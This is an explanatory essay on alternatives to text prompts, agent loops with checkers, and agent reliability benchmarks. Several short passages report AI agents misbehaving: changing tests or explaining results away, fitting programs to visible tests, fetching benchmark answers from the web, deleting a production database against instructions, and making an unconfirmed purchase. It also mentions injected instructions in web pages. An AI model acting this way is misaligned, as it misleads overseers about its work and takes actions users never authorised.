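Words are particularly clumsy for describing pictures. Someone who wants a tree moved to the left can draw it there much more easily than describe the position. While Agrawala was criticizing text prompts, he was also helping to build an alternative called ControlNet, which Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023) presented in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. ControlNet lets users guide an image model with an input picture, which can be a sketch, the outlines of a photo, a map of distances from the camera, or a stick figure showing a pose.

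*Controllable Text-to-Image Generation with GPT-4* (2023) explains how it works. ControlNet starts with a trained image model, Stable Diffusion, and freezes its parameters. It then copies the part of the model that encodes the image and trains the copy to use the extra picture. In simplified form, the two parts combine as

output = F(x) + Z(G(x, c)).

Here x is the image in progress, c is the user's sketch or pose, F is the frozen model and G is the trainable copy. The text prompt goes into both F and G. Z is a connecting layer that multiplies its input by a weight w and adds a constant b. Both w and b start at zero, so at first Z contributes nothing and the combined model draws exactly as the original did. Training then gradually increases the influence of the sketch or pose. It can start with w at zero because the effect of a small change in w depends on Z's input, which is not zero. The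 original model keeps what it learned from billions of images, and Zhang and colleagues could train the new part robustly with fewer than 50,000 examples.

A user can combine several such controls, with or without a text prompt. But a pose doesn't specify who is posing. In one of the paper's examples, the optional prompt "chef in kitchen" does. A sketch fixes positions and shapes, but color, material and mood still depend on the words or on chance. Similarly, in inpainting, the marked region determines where the image changes, and the words describe what should appear there.

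### Prompts as objects on the screen

Riche, Offenwanger and colleagues (2025) go further in *AI-Instruments* and turn prompts themselves into objects that users can move, combine and save. They built four such objects for making images.

| Object | What the user does with it |
|---|---|
| Fragment | Changes one part of a prompt, such as "style: illustration," on a separate card, or drags the card onto another picture |
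| Container | Gets four variations on a picture, such as different art styles |
| Lens | Lays a frame over a picture to build a scene around it or change its style |
| Brush | Paints over part of a picture to change it, after typing a prompt or picking up a style from another picture |

A user of the brush may type nothing, but the image model still receives a text prompt. When the user roughly paints over a castle, for example, a program finds the castle's exact outline. GPT-4o then writes a prompt that combines the picture, the selected part and the brush's instruction. Stable Diffusion uses this prompt to redraw the region, and ControlNet helps preserve what should stay the same.

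Twelve people from a large organization, all of whom used generative AI at least weekly, tried the four objects and an ordinary chat box in hour-long sessions. All 12 liked being able to select exactly what to change, see several results side by side, and take a style from an example. One participant said the brush could recognize a style they couldn't put into words.

This unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers asked everyone to name both an advantage and a disadvantage of each object compared with chat. They collected opinions and did not measure whether people worked faster or made better pictures. Participants also watched a video before using each object, whereas a text box hardly needs one.

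The objects also had disadvantages. One participant felt that they required many actions where a prompt would need only a little typing, and another said, "It's faster to get exactly what I want with prompting." A third thought a new prompt might be better for major changes. Old edits sometimes disappeared, whereas a chat keeps a record of every prompt and result. One participant also noted that people can use a chat by speech alone, while objects on a screen exclude those who can't easily use them. Riche and colleagues respond that such tools should work more closely with chat and could let users see the prompts that the objects generate. Showing the prompts would also reduce the confusion that hidden rewriting can cause.

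### What fixed controls give up

These preferences point to the main argument for text, which is that people can use it to ask for things a fixed set of buttons can't provide. Subramonyam and colleagues contrast a chatbot with a calculator, whose buttons show exactly what it can do and always do the same thing. The calculator is much easier to predict, but it can't write a toast for Taylor.

More buttons would not solve this. A panel with ten menus of five options each allows nearly ten million combinations (5^10), but none would have put the food stalls in Agrawala's picture of the church unless the designer had thought of Japanese hot-dog stalls. With a text prompt, he could type the name "Japadog" and see whether it produced the stalls. Text also allows a request at any level of detail, from "make it sadder" to the exact wording of a sign, and the same box works for a letter, a program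 or a picture.

People need little teaching to start using a text prompt because they already know how to write a request, even if they then struggle to get a good result. They can also save a prompt, send it to a colleague, run it on a hundred cases or give it to an optimizer. Researchers could see the exploits in optimized prompts because they could read the prompts. A long series of clicks and brushstrokes is harder to inspect or pass on unless the software turns it into a written record.

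The strongest alternatives therefore keep text and add other ways of giving instructions. In DirectGPT, users point to the thing they want to change and describe the change in words. ControlNet lets them set the layout with a sketch and describe the subject in text. Fixed menus make more sense when the range of tasks is narrow and the designer knows what the tasks are, as when users choose the length and tone of an email.

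### If a person read the prompt

Imagining a skilled person receiving the same prompt helps distinguish a problem with text from a problem with the model. If that person would have the same trouble, better training alone is unlikely to fix it. Otherwise, the problem lies with the model, and replacing the text box would not address it.

| Complaint | If a skilled person read the prompt | What could help |
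|---|---|---|
| Words describe positions and visual styles badly | It would remain | Sketches, examples and pointing |
| An empty box doesn't show what is possible | It would remain until the person made suggestions | Menus, examples and suggestions |
| A typing error changes the answer | It would mostly disappear | A less sensitive model |
| Details from earlier messages get lost | It would mostly disappear | Training on conversations |
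| The same request gives different results | It would remain for drawings but mostly disappear for arithmetic | A more consistent model, or tools that keep the good parts |
| A hidden program changes the request | It would disappear | Showing the rewritten prompt or letting users turn rewriting off |

By this test, Morris's complaints about spelling and odd phrasing are mainly about models and should matter less as models improve, while her case for sketching and pointing is about text itself and holds however well models interpret it. The gulf of envisioning is harder to classify. A person who hasn't decided what the toast for Taylor should be like can't choose the right menu option either, although a good set of examples might help them decide.

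Agrawala's complaint about unpredictability is mostly about models, and new controls for those models have the same problem. Riche and colleagues' lenses look like ordinary graphical tools, but removing a lens doesn't restore the previous picture the way removing an effect should in such tools. The model draws the image again, and the result is always slightly different.

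## How do agents take over the trial and error?

Unpredictable output matters less if a program checks it and tries again before the user sees it. An agent can do this because it runs a model in a loop with tools for tasks such as opening files, searching the web or running code. After each action, it uses the result to choose the next one. Unlike a prompt optimizer, it usually revises the output rather than the prompt.

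Suppose a shop owner has a script that adds up the month's sales from a spreadsheet, and tells a coding agent, "The sales report crashes. Please fix it." The table shows what the agent might do, and what the owner would have to do if they used a chatbot that can only reply with text.

| Step | Agent | Owner with a plain chatbot | New prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the files | Opens the script, the spreadsheet and the script's tests | Finds the relevant code and pastes it into the chat | Yes |
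| 2. Plan | Works out that a blank cell causes the crash, and plans to count blanks as zero | Reads the chatbot's explanation | No |
| 3. Edit | Changes the script | Copies the new code into the script | No |
| 4. Run the tests | Runs them, and one fails | Runs the script | No |
| 5. Read the errors | Finds that the report should list blank sales separately | Pastes the error message into the chat and asks for a correction | Yes |
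| 6. Revise | Changes the script and returns to step 4 | Copies the corrected code and returns to step 4 | No |
| 7. Stop | Stops when every test passes, and describes the change | Stops when the report looks right | No |

With the chatbot, the owner has to write another prompt after every failed run. The agent repeats steps 4 to 6 without one.

The model inside the loop still only writes text. To use a tool, it writes a request in a fixed format, for example to run a named test. The software around it carries out the request, adds the result to the text so far and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model writes an ordinary reply or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. In Ark, the coding agent that *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) examines, the whole loop takes 18 lines of code.

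### Writing without a backspace key

The argument for agents is that single outputs are unreliable, but a system can generate an output, check it, fix the faults and repeat until the check passes.

In his newsletter piece *Agentic Design Patterns Part 1*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2024) compared ordinary use of a language model to asking someone to write an essay straight through without backspacing. He cited results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. With a single answer to each problem, GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% and GPT-4 solved 67.0%. In an agent loop, GPT-3.5 solved up to 95.1%, a gain of as many as 47 percentage points, compared with 19 from switching to GPT-4 without the loop.

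His next letter, *Agentic Design Patterns Part 2, Reflection*, describes how to automate the feedback that a chatbot user gives by hand. The system prompts the model to criticize its own code and then to rewrite the code using that criticism. It can also run unit tests, which check whether code gives the expected result for a particular input.

The 95.1% was the highest result in a comparison of several research teams, so it doesn't show what a typical loop achieved. Later work also suggests that such gains depend heavily on how researchers measure them. *QualityFlow* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models write, test and debug programs. The system raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on MBPP, another set of simple programming problems, from 81.0% to 94.2%, but only from 78.3% to 79.9% on a version with more thorough tests. In the ordinary version, the system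 could read the tests that decided its score, although it couldn't run them, so much of the gain probably came from fitting the programs to those tests.

### Seventeen engineering problems

More recently, *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) compared single answers with two agents on 17 tasks in finite element analysis. Engineers use this method to calculate, for example, how a plate bends by dividing it into many small pieces. For a single answer, the model wrote the program in one reply and could not run it. SimpleAgent, a basic loop, let the model run code and revise it before submitting. OpenHands, a general-purpose agent, added tools such as a web browser and files that persisted between steps. Each model tried each task five times under each condition.

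| Model | Single answer | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 85.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 75.3% | 82.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 72.9% | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6% | 60.0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 57.6% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 65.9% | 44.7% |

SimpleAgent raised every model's score. DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate doubled, but the others gained only 2 to 11 points, and 2 points is two more successes in 85 runs. OpenHands lowered Kimi K3's score. On one task, all five of Kimi K3's single answers succeeded, but all five of its OpenHands runs used up their token budget without submitting anything.

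Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.1% with single answers, a lead of only one run over Claude Opus 5 with SimpleAgent, the best of these six models in a loop. In Ng's figures, an older model in a loop had scored higher than a newer model giving single answers. Here the stronger model did at least as well without a loop.

### What the checker lets through

Suppose a loop allows five tries, each with an independent 30% chance of being right, and a perfect checker identifies any right output. The loop then finds a right output 1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83% of the time.

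Now suppose the checker also passes 10% of wrong outputs. Each try has a 30% chance of producing a right output that passes, a 7% chance (0.1 × 0.7) of producing a wrong output that passes, and a 63% chance of producing an output that fails. Of the outputs that pass, 0.30/0.37, or about 81%, are right. More tries make it more likely that an output will pass, but they don't change this share.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the general formula. Let p be the chance that a try is right, τ the chance that the checker accepts a right output, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The chance that any one try passes is s = τp + f(1 − p), and the chance of ending up with a right output after n tries is

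(τp / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^n].

The second factor approaches 1 as the number of tries grows, so the product can't exceed the first factor, τp/s. The table applies the formula to the example, assuming the system submits the first output that passes.

| Tries allowed | Right output, perfect checker | Right output, flawed checker | Wrong output, flawed checker | Nothing passes, flawed checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
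| 1 | 30% | 30% | 7% | 63% |
| 5 | 83% | 73% | 17% | 10% |
| 10 | 97% | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| No limit | 100% | 81% | 19% | 0% |

A checker that passed only 1% of wrong outputs would raise the ceiling to 98%. For a given model, then, the ceiling depends on the quality of the checker. A better model also helps, because it produces fewer wrong outputs for the checker to miss. If each try were right 60% of the time, the ceiling with the original checker would be 94%.

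If a checker never accepts wrong outputs, rejecting right ones does less harm, because it only means extra tries. But the checker in the example does accept some wrong outputs, so if it also rejected half of the right ones, the ceiling would fall from 81% to 68%.

### An answer that passes on the fifth try

The calculation assumes that every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that the model succeeds 60% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half. The average success rate is still 30%, and an output that passes on the first try is still right 81% of the time. But most tasks that remain after four failures are impossible, so an output that first passes on the fifth try is right only 13% of the time. With no limit on tries, 47% of accepted outputs are right.

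Repeated tries can solve fewer problems than the average success rate suggests. Iyengar reports that the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded on an average of 27% of its tries at 128 mathematics problems. If the problems had been equally hard, ten tries at each would have solved 96% of them. The estimate from the measured success rates was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found that answers accepted after many failed attempts were more likely to be wrong.

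Even free retries can do harm if a wrong output is worse than no output. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, let models retry HumanEval problems until a program passed the ordinary tests, then checked the accepted programs with a larger set of tests. When they penalized faulty programs, the best number of tries was often below ten, and for weak models with high penalties it could be zero. Weaker models also produced more faulty programs that passed the ordinary tests, and many of these models could not have matched a single try by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries.

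Adding more checkers helps less than it might seem, because they often make the same mistakes. On one set of mathematics problems in Iyengar's analysis, a third of the wrong answers were marked correct by at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

These calculations assume fresh, independent tries, but coding agents more often repair a failed attempt. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, describes repair as a bet that feedback is worth more than independence. An error message can make the next try much more likely to succeed, but repair can also preserve a misunderstanding that a fresh start might have avoided. With either method, a faulty program can still pass a weak check.

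### Tests that share the mistake

*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) varied the feedback while keeping the tasks the same. Seven models wrote control software for five simulated machines, such as a tank with a pump. Each model tried each task three times under each feedback condition, for 105 runs per condition.

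| Feedback before the final result | Successful runs out of 105 |
|---|---|
| None, with one submission and no testing tools | 37 |
| The agent's own tests, with one submission | 39 |
| Pass or fail from the hidden tests, with repeated submissions | 48 |
| Detailed errors from the hidden tests, with repeated submissions | 56 |

Letting the agents test their own work made almost no difference. Feedback from the hidden tests helped more, but part of the improvement may have come from the extra submissions. In the simplest task, a pump has to start when the tank's level falls below 30, stop when it rises above 80, and otherwise stay as it is. An agent can easily test the two limits and forget the range between them, so its own tests can miss a fault there.

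Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 wrong programs that agents had submitted in their experiment, all of which the agents had tested in some way. In 73% of cases, the tests covered too few situations, and in 70%, the agent relied on general signs of correctness that a wrong program could also show. In 28.5%, the tests and the program shared an unverified assumption or error. Kimi K3, for example, misinterpreted a material property and used the same misinterpretation to calculate the expected results for its tests. In 12%, the agent responded to a discrepancy by changing the test or explaining the result away. These percentages are rough because language models classified the cases, and three of them agreed completely on only 104.

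A separate tester can catch some of these errors. Hamdi and colleagues had one model write programs and another test them from the task description, without seeing the source code. With GPT-6 Astra as the programmer and Claude Fable 5.1 as the tester, 92.9% of runs succeeded, compared with 88.2% when the roles were reversed. With single answers, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 82.4% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1 87.1%. But the researchers did not try either model alone in a loop, so some of the improvement may have come from being able to run the code rather than from having a separate tester.

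### Finding what the user left out

Agents also look for information that the user didn't supply. Developers use the term "context engineering" for the wider task of choosing what a model reads, including instructions, files, search results, records of earlier work and tool output. In the sales report example, the owner never mentioned blank cells, but the agent found one in the spreadsheet and learned from a test how to treat it. With a chatbot, the owner would have had to know that the blank cell mattered.

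Looking things up replaces some of the model's assumptions with facts. But *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues, 2026) advises against supplying everything available, because models tend to use information at the beginning and end of a long text better than information in the middle. It recommends storing lasting facts, such as a project's standards, separately from the details of the current task, and leaving out anything that neither affects the answer nor helps to check it. Outside material is also a security risk, because a web page or file can contain instructions meant to manipulate the agent.

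Agents seem better at finding where to change the code than at working out what a good result requires. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares the information that coding agents established before writing code with a list of what they needed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, covered 79.7% of the points about where to make a change, 64.5% of those about how to make it, and 41.6% of those about constraints and how to check the result. Two other agents showed the same pattern. An agent may respect a constraint without stating it, so the true gap could be smaller.

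Agents can't find some missing information by searching, because only the user knows it. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, research agents given vaguer questions searched more widely, but their search terms drew less on the user's question. Their citations supported the reports about as well as they did for more specific questions. A report can therefore pass a check of its sources and still answer a different question from the one the user had in mind.

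### How quick is a quick pit stop?

The alternative is to ask the user. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents know when to ask. They altered 300 database and software tasks so that three to five necessary details in each were missing, ambiguous or contradictory. One database question, for instance, asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents could ask a simulated person questions, but the person answered only those that addressed one of these details.

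The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed in at least one of three tries.

| Model | Database tasks, all details given | Database tasks, agent had to ask | Software tasks, all details given | Software tasks, agent had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
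| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The two GPT models mostly guessed, asking about only 14% to 27% of the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in database tasks. In software tasks it asked about 35%, and about a quarter of its questions there were relevant.

The test is deliberately harsh. The researchers chose details that an agent could not look up or guess, and an agent had to resolve every gap to succeed. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of noticing each of four gaps, it notices all four only 14% of the time. Ordinary requests probably contain fewer such gaps, and a sensible guess will often be enough. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may ask more. Still, they asked about a low share of the gaps, which is a weakness however strict the scoring.

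Asking everything at the start would not solve the problem, because many questions arise only after the agent has seen the data. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

An agent that asks about everything is also a nuisance. Trinh and colleagues therefore scored questioning by the harmonic mean

2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of questions that are relevant and R is the share of gaps that the agent asks about. An agent that finds 80% of the gaps by asking dozens of questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores only 14.5%. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on a reward based on this score improved both its questions and its results.

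Differences between runs can also reveal what to ask the user. ClarifyGPT has a model write several programs from the same request and checks whether they behave differently. If one program counts a blank sale as zero and another leaves it out, the request didn't specify how to handle blanks. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that this earlier method asks many unnecessary questions, while agents that decide for themselves often miss necessary ones. CONTRA's own method filters the questions before asking the user any.

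In *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave models vague requests for games, apps and websites. Letting the models ask simulated users questions first improved both their written requirements and the resulting code. But the models that asked the best questions did not necessarily write the best requirements, and long conversations with vague users produced little. New requirements often appeared late, when the simulated users changed their minds.

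### A checklist for a picture

Image agents use the same loop. For Agrawala's church, an agent might first list requirements, such as an intact building, rain, food stalls and a correctly spelled sign. It would then generate a picture, inspect it and try again if something was missing.

An agent can't test a picture by running it, as it could a program, so another model that can interpret images usually checks it. In *COMFYCLAW* (2026), this model turns the prompt into a list of requirements, such as the number of objects, their positions and the style. It marks each one as passed or failed, gives reasons, and scores the picture's overall detail from 0 to 10. The agent uses the failures to plan the next picture. It stops when the combined score is high enough or it runs out of rounds, then returns the highest-scoring picture. In *ImageRSI* (2026), some faults also rule out a picture whatever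 its score.

*RS-Gen* (2026) gives its agent editing tools as well as image generators, so the agent doesn't always have to start over to correct a fault. This is closer to refinement in Agrawala's sense, provided the edit doesn't change the rest of the picture.

The main weakness of this approach is that the checker can misread images. Misreading images caused most of the wrong answers in the benchmark by Kelly and colleagues. If the checker miscounts the food stalls, the agent may accept a bad picture or redo a good one. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a loop is no better than a single attempt when the generator and the checker share the same bias. Choosing the highest-scoring picture also favors pictures that the checker has overrated, just as an optimizer's search favors overrated prompts.

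Even a checker that never miscounted could only test whether the picture matched the user's request. It could confirm that Agrawala's church had rain and neon signs, but he would still have to look at the picture to decide whether it felt like *Blade Runner*.

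## How reliable are agents given a plain request?

An agent spares the user much of the prompting only if the user can make a request and rely on the result. The user can't judge this from an average success rate. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks might always succeed on the same 80%, or it might have a 20% chance of failing on any task. The average also doesn't show whether a different phrasing of the request would have changed the result.

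Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton measured these other properties in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They defined twelve metrics in four groups, borrowing ideas from fields where failures are dangerous, such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Group | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs of a task go the same way? | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
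| Robustness | Does the agent cope with changed conditions? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded requests |
| Predictability | Does the agent's stated confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them |
| Safety | Does the agent break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of 165 questions that may require searching the web, reading files or running code, and each has one short correct answer. In τ-bench, an agent works for an airline and changes bookings or issues refunds for a simulated customer. The agent succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the right state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

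### Succeeding once and succeeding again

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) defines pass^k as the chance that an agent succeeds on all k runs of a task. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each run has a pass^8 of 43% (0.9^8).

Another agent might always succeed on 90% of tasks and never on the rest. Its average is also 90%, and its pass^8 is the same. This agent is easier to work with, because someone can find out which tasks it fails and give those to a person.

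Rabanser and colleagues distinguish these two agents with a metric called outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs of a task that succeed, the task scores

(2p − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds, 0.64 if 90% do, and 0 if half do. The first agent would score 0.64 and the second 1. But the formula treats success and failure alike, so a task that always fails also scores 1.

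The first version of the study, from February 2026, miscalculated this metric. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the detailed scores, explains that any task without a unanimous result received a zero, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored as low as one that succeeded about half the time. Under the corrected formula, four out of five scores 0.36. The study's main conclusion did not change.

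The corrected scores are still slightly too high, because the researchers planned only five runs of each task. Five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, and an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

### Nearly twice as accurate, hardly more consistent

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. GPT-5.5 seems to be an example. On GAIA, it was nearly twice as accurate as GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning, released four months earlier, but its outcome consistency was almost the same.

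The table's first two columns of figures come from two pages of Princeton's tracker, *Benchmark* for GAIA and *Provider* for Google's models. The last column is an estimate calculated from those figures.

| Model and release date | Accuracy on GAIA | Outcome consistency | Chance that a success repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 12.9% | 0.84 | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.73 | 84% |
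| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.83 | 93% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 94% |

If GPT-5.5 succeeds at a task once, it has an estimated 80% chance of succeeding again. With five runs per task, the share of pairs of runs in which one succeeds and the other fails is 0.625 × (1 − consistency). For GPT-5.5, that is 0.625 × 0.40, or 25%. The first run is the successful one in half of these pairs, or 12.5% of all pairs. GPT-5.5 succeeds in 62.8% of runs, so both runs succeed in 62.8% − 12.5% = 50.3% of pairs. Dividing 50.3% by 62.8% gives the 80%.

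Measured this way, GPT-5.5 was much more dependable than GPT-5.2. A user who had seen it complete a task could expect it to do so again 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the older model. Outcome consistency doesn't show this improvement because it counts consistent failure the same as consistent success. Accuracies of 33% and 63% are about equally far from 50%, so a model can move from one to the other without becoming any more consistent by this measure. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash have the same score, although one's consistent results were mostly failures and the other's were mostly successes.

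GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 79.5% and a consistency of 0.83 on τ-bench, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 60.3% and 0.80 for the older model. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench makes consistent behavior easier because its tasks are more structured. An agent that searches the open web can go wrong in many more ways.

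### How far does reliability lag?

The researchers also combine consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score. They leave out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. The reliability score rose from 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.85 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while average accuracy on the two benchmarks rose from 16.7% to 80.0%.

These figures make the lag look larger than it is, because reliability scores started higher. An agent that fails nearly every task can still score well for consistency and for coping with faults, so even Claude 3 Haiku began at 0.69. A fairer comparison is how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score each measure covered. Accuracy covered 76% and reliability 52%, so reliability did lag, but its improvement was not small.

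Progress also differed between the metrics. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku completed 36% of tasks without breaking a rule, while GPT-5.5 did so on 94%. A language model judged the violations, so these percentages are approximate, but errors in judging are unlikely to explain such a large difference on their own. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Resource use was much less steady. GPT-5.5's resource consistency score on GAIA implies that the money, time and tool calls it used on a task typically varied by about half their average from run to run. The cost of one run of a research task is therefore only a rough guide to the cost of the next.

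The newest models in the study are from May 2026. Newer models answer single questions very consistently, as indicated by GPT-6.2 Astra's nearly equal scores for one right answer and four in a row. But a research task can involve dozens of searches and decisions, so this result doesn't show that agents built on the newest models are equally consistent.

### The same request in other words

Prompt robustness is an agent's accuracy on reworded requests divided by its accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. An agent that completes 80% of the original tasks and 72% of the reworded ones scores 0.9.

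GPT-4o rewrote every task five times the way people type, with abbreviations, missing words and small typos. One question became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)."

| Model | Prompt robustness on GAIA | Prompt robustness on τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.86 | 0.84 |
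| GPT-5.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.88 | 0.92 |

On GAIA, rewording lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 33% to about 24% and GPT-5.5's from 63% to about 57%. Newer models usually lost less accuracy to careless phrasing, but they still lost some. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misunderstanding does more damage on GAIA because it can send the agent on an entirely different search, while a misread request to an airline still leads to one of a few possible actions.

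A perfect prompt robustness score doesn't mean that the agent is good. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a robustness of 1.00 and an accuracy of 20.5%, so the model mostly failed however the customer worded the request. Changes in individual tasks can also cancel out, as in the earlier tests of wording. With only 26 τ-bench tasks, a single task can change the accuracy by almost 4 points.

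Some rewordings also changed the difficulty of the question. One version of the Eiffel Tower question named France and Paris, giving the agent information it would otherwise have had to work out. Other rewordings may have made the instructions about the form of the answer less clear. GAIA requires the answer to match the expected text apart from minor formatting, so an agent could lose credit for a correct answer in the wrong form.

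Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical faults well but are sensitive to phrasing. However, their test for faults was fairly mild. In the published pseudocode, the testing software breaks 20% of tool calls but retries each broken call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. An error therefore reaches the agent on only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The high scores for handling faults may be due more to these retries than to the agents.

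Gupta's ReliabilityBench also found that agents succeeded less often when requests were altered. In a typical task, the agent had to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a customer named Bob. Agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 96.9% of runs with the original requests and 88.1% with the most heavily altered ones. GPT-4o showed a similar decline.

Both models are old, and the benchmark has only 20 tasks. Gemini failed 14 more times in 160 runs. Each task accounts for eight of those runs, so trouble with two tasks could explain the whole difference. The alterations also went beyond wording. They included irrelevant information and customers who corrected themselves partway through, and difficulty handling a correction is a different weakness from difficulty with a synonym.

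Leaving something out of a request seems to do far more harm than phrasing it badly, for coding agents as for single answers. In the experiment by Trinh and colleagues, removing necessary details from software tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's successes by 86%, whereas rewording cut GPT-5.5's successes on GAIA by about 9%. The tasks and models differ, and the missing details were unusually hard to guess, so the real difference is probably smaller.

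### When two runs should differ

Consistency isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be of little use if it produced the same ideas every time. They recommend that people who use agents for such work give consistency less weight or none.

This objection applies mainly to the metrics that compare how an agent works. An agent that solves a problem differently each time scores lower on the metrics for the types and order of its actions. That matters to a company that has to audit every step, but not to someone who only wants the answer. Trying several routes can also help an agent get past an obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues give this variety as one reason larger models are often less consistent than smaller ones. Some small models may also look consistent because they fail so often.

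Outcome consistency is different because it depends only on whether each run succeeded. Ten different toasts for Taylor would get a perfect score if all ten were good. The user wants variety in what the request left open, such as the jokes, but not in what it specified, such as Taylor's name. A low temperature reduces both kinds of variation, so it is a poor way to keep the name fixed while letting the jokes vary. An agent also can't always tell whether the user left a detail open on purpose or forgot it.

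### If agents almost always succeed

Rabanser and colleagues also consider the objection that reliability will improve on its own as models improve, since an agent with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent. They reply that accuracy guarantees consistency only when it is perfect, and that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks.

The objection is stronger than their reply suggests, because high accuracy forces consistency up well before accuracy reaches 100%. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%.

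But the remaining failures can matter more as people give agents more work. If each step in a 20-step job has an independent 99% chance of going right, the whole job succeeds 82% of the time. Greater accuracy encourages users to delegate longer jobs, so they may see about as many failed jobs as before.

People may also check less as agents improve, so a more accurate agent could leave more unnoticed mistakes. In a hypothetical example, an agent fails on 20% of tasks, and its user inspects every result and catches 90% of the failures. Then 2% of tasks end in an unnoticed mistake. If a better agent fails on only 3% of tasks, and the user therefore inspects one result in five, still catching 90% of the failures among those inspected, about 2.5% of tasks end in an unnoticed mistake.

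The severity of a failure matters as well as its frequency. An agent that deletes a folder once does more harm than one that gets the folder's name wrong ten times. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding agent from Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

Rabanser and colleagues therefore argue that the required reliability depends on whether a person reviews the work before it takes effect. A programmer can discard a bad suggestion from a coding assistant, but if an airline's customer service agent refunds the wrong amount, the money is already spent. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to the programmer but unacceptable to the airline.

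### What is left for the user

An agent can work out many of the steps, but the user still has to say what the work is for and what the agent must not do. In the earlier example, the shop owner asked an agent to fix a sales report that crashed. A better request would add that the monthly total must match the bank statement, and that the agent may change the script but not the spreadsheet. The owner would tell a new employee the same things, and doesn't need to know any prompting techniques to include them.

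The limits matter because an agent can follow the words of a request in a way the user never considered. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission for actions nobody intended. In a milder example, the Princeton researchers checked their GAIA setup and found many cases in which an agent went straight to a website that hosted the benchmark's answers. Looking up the answer completed the agent's task but made the test worthless. The researchers blocked common sites of this kind and closed two other ways of reaching the answers before publishing their final results.

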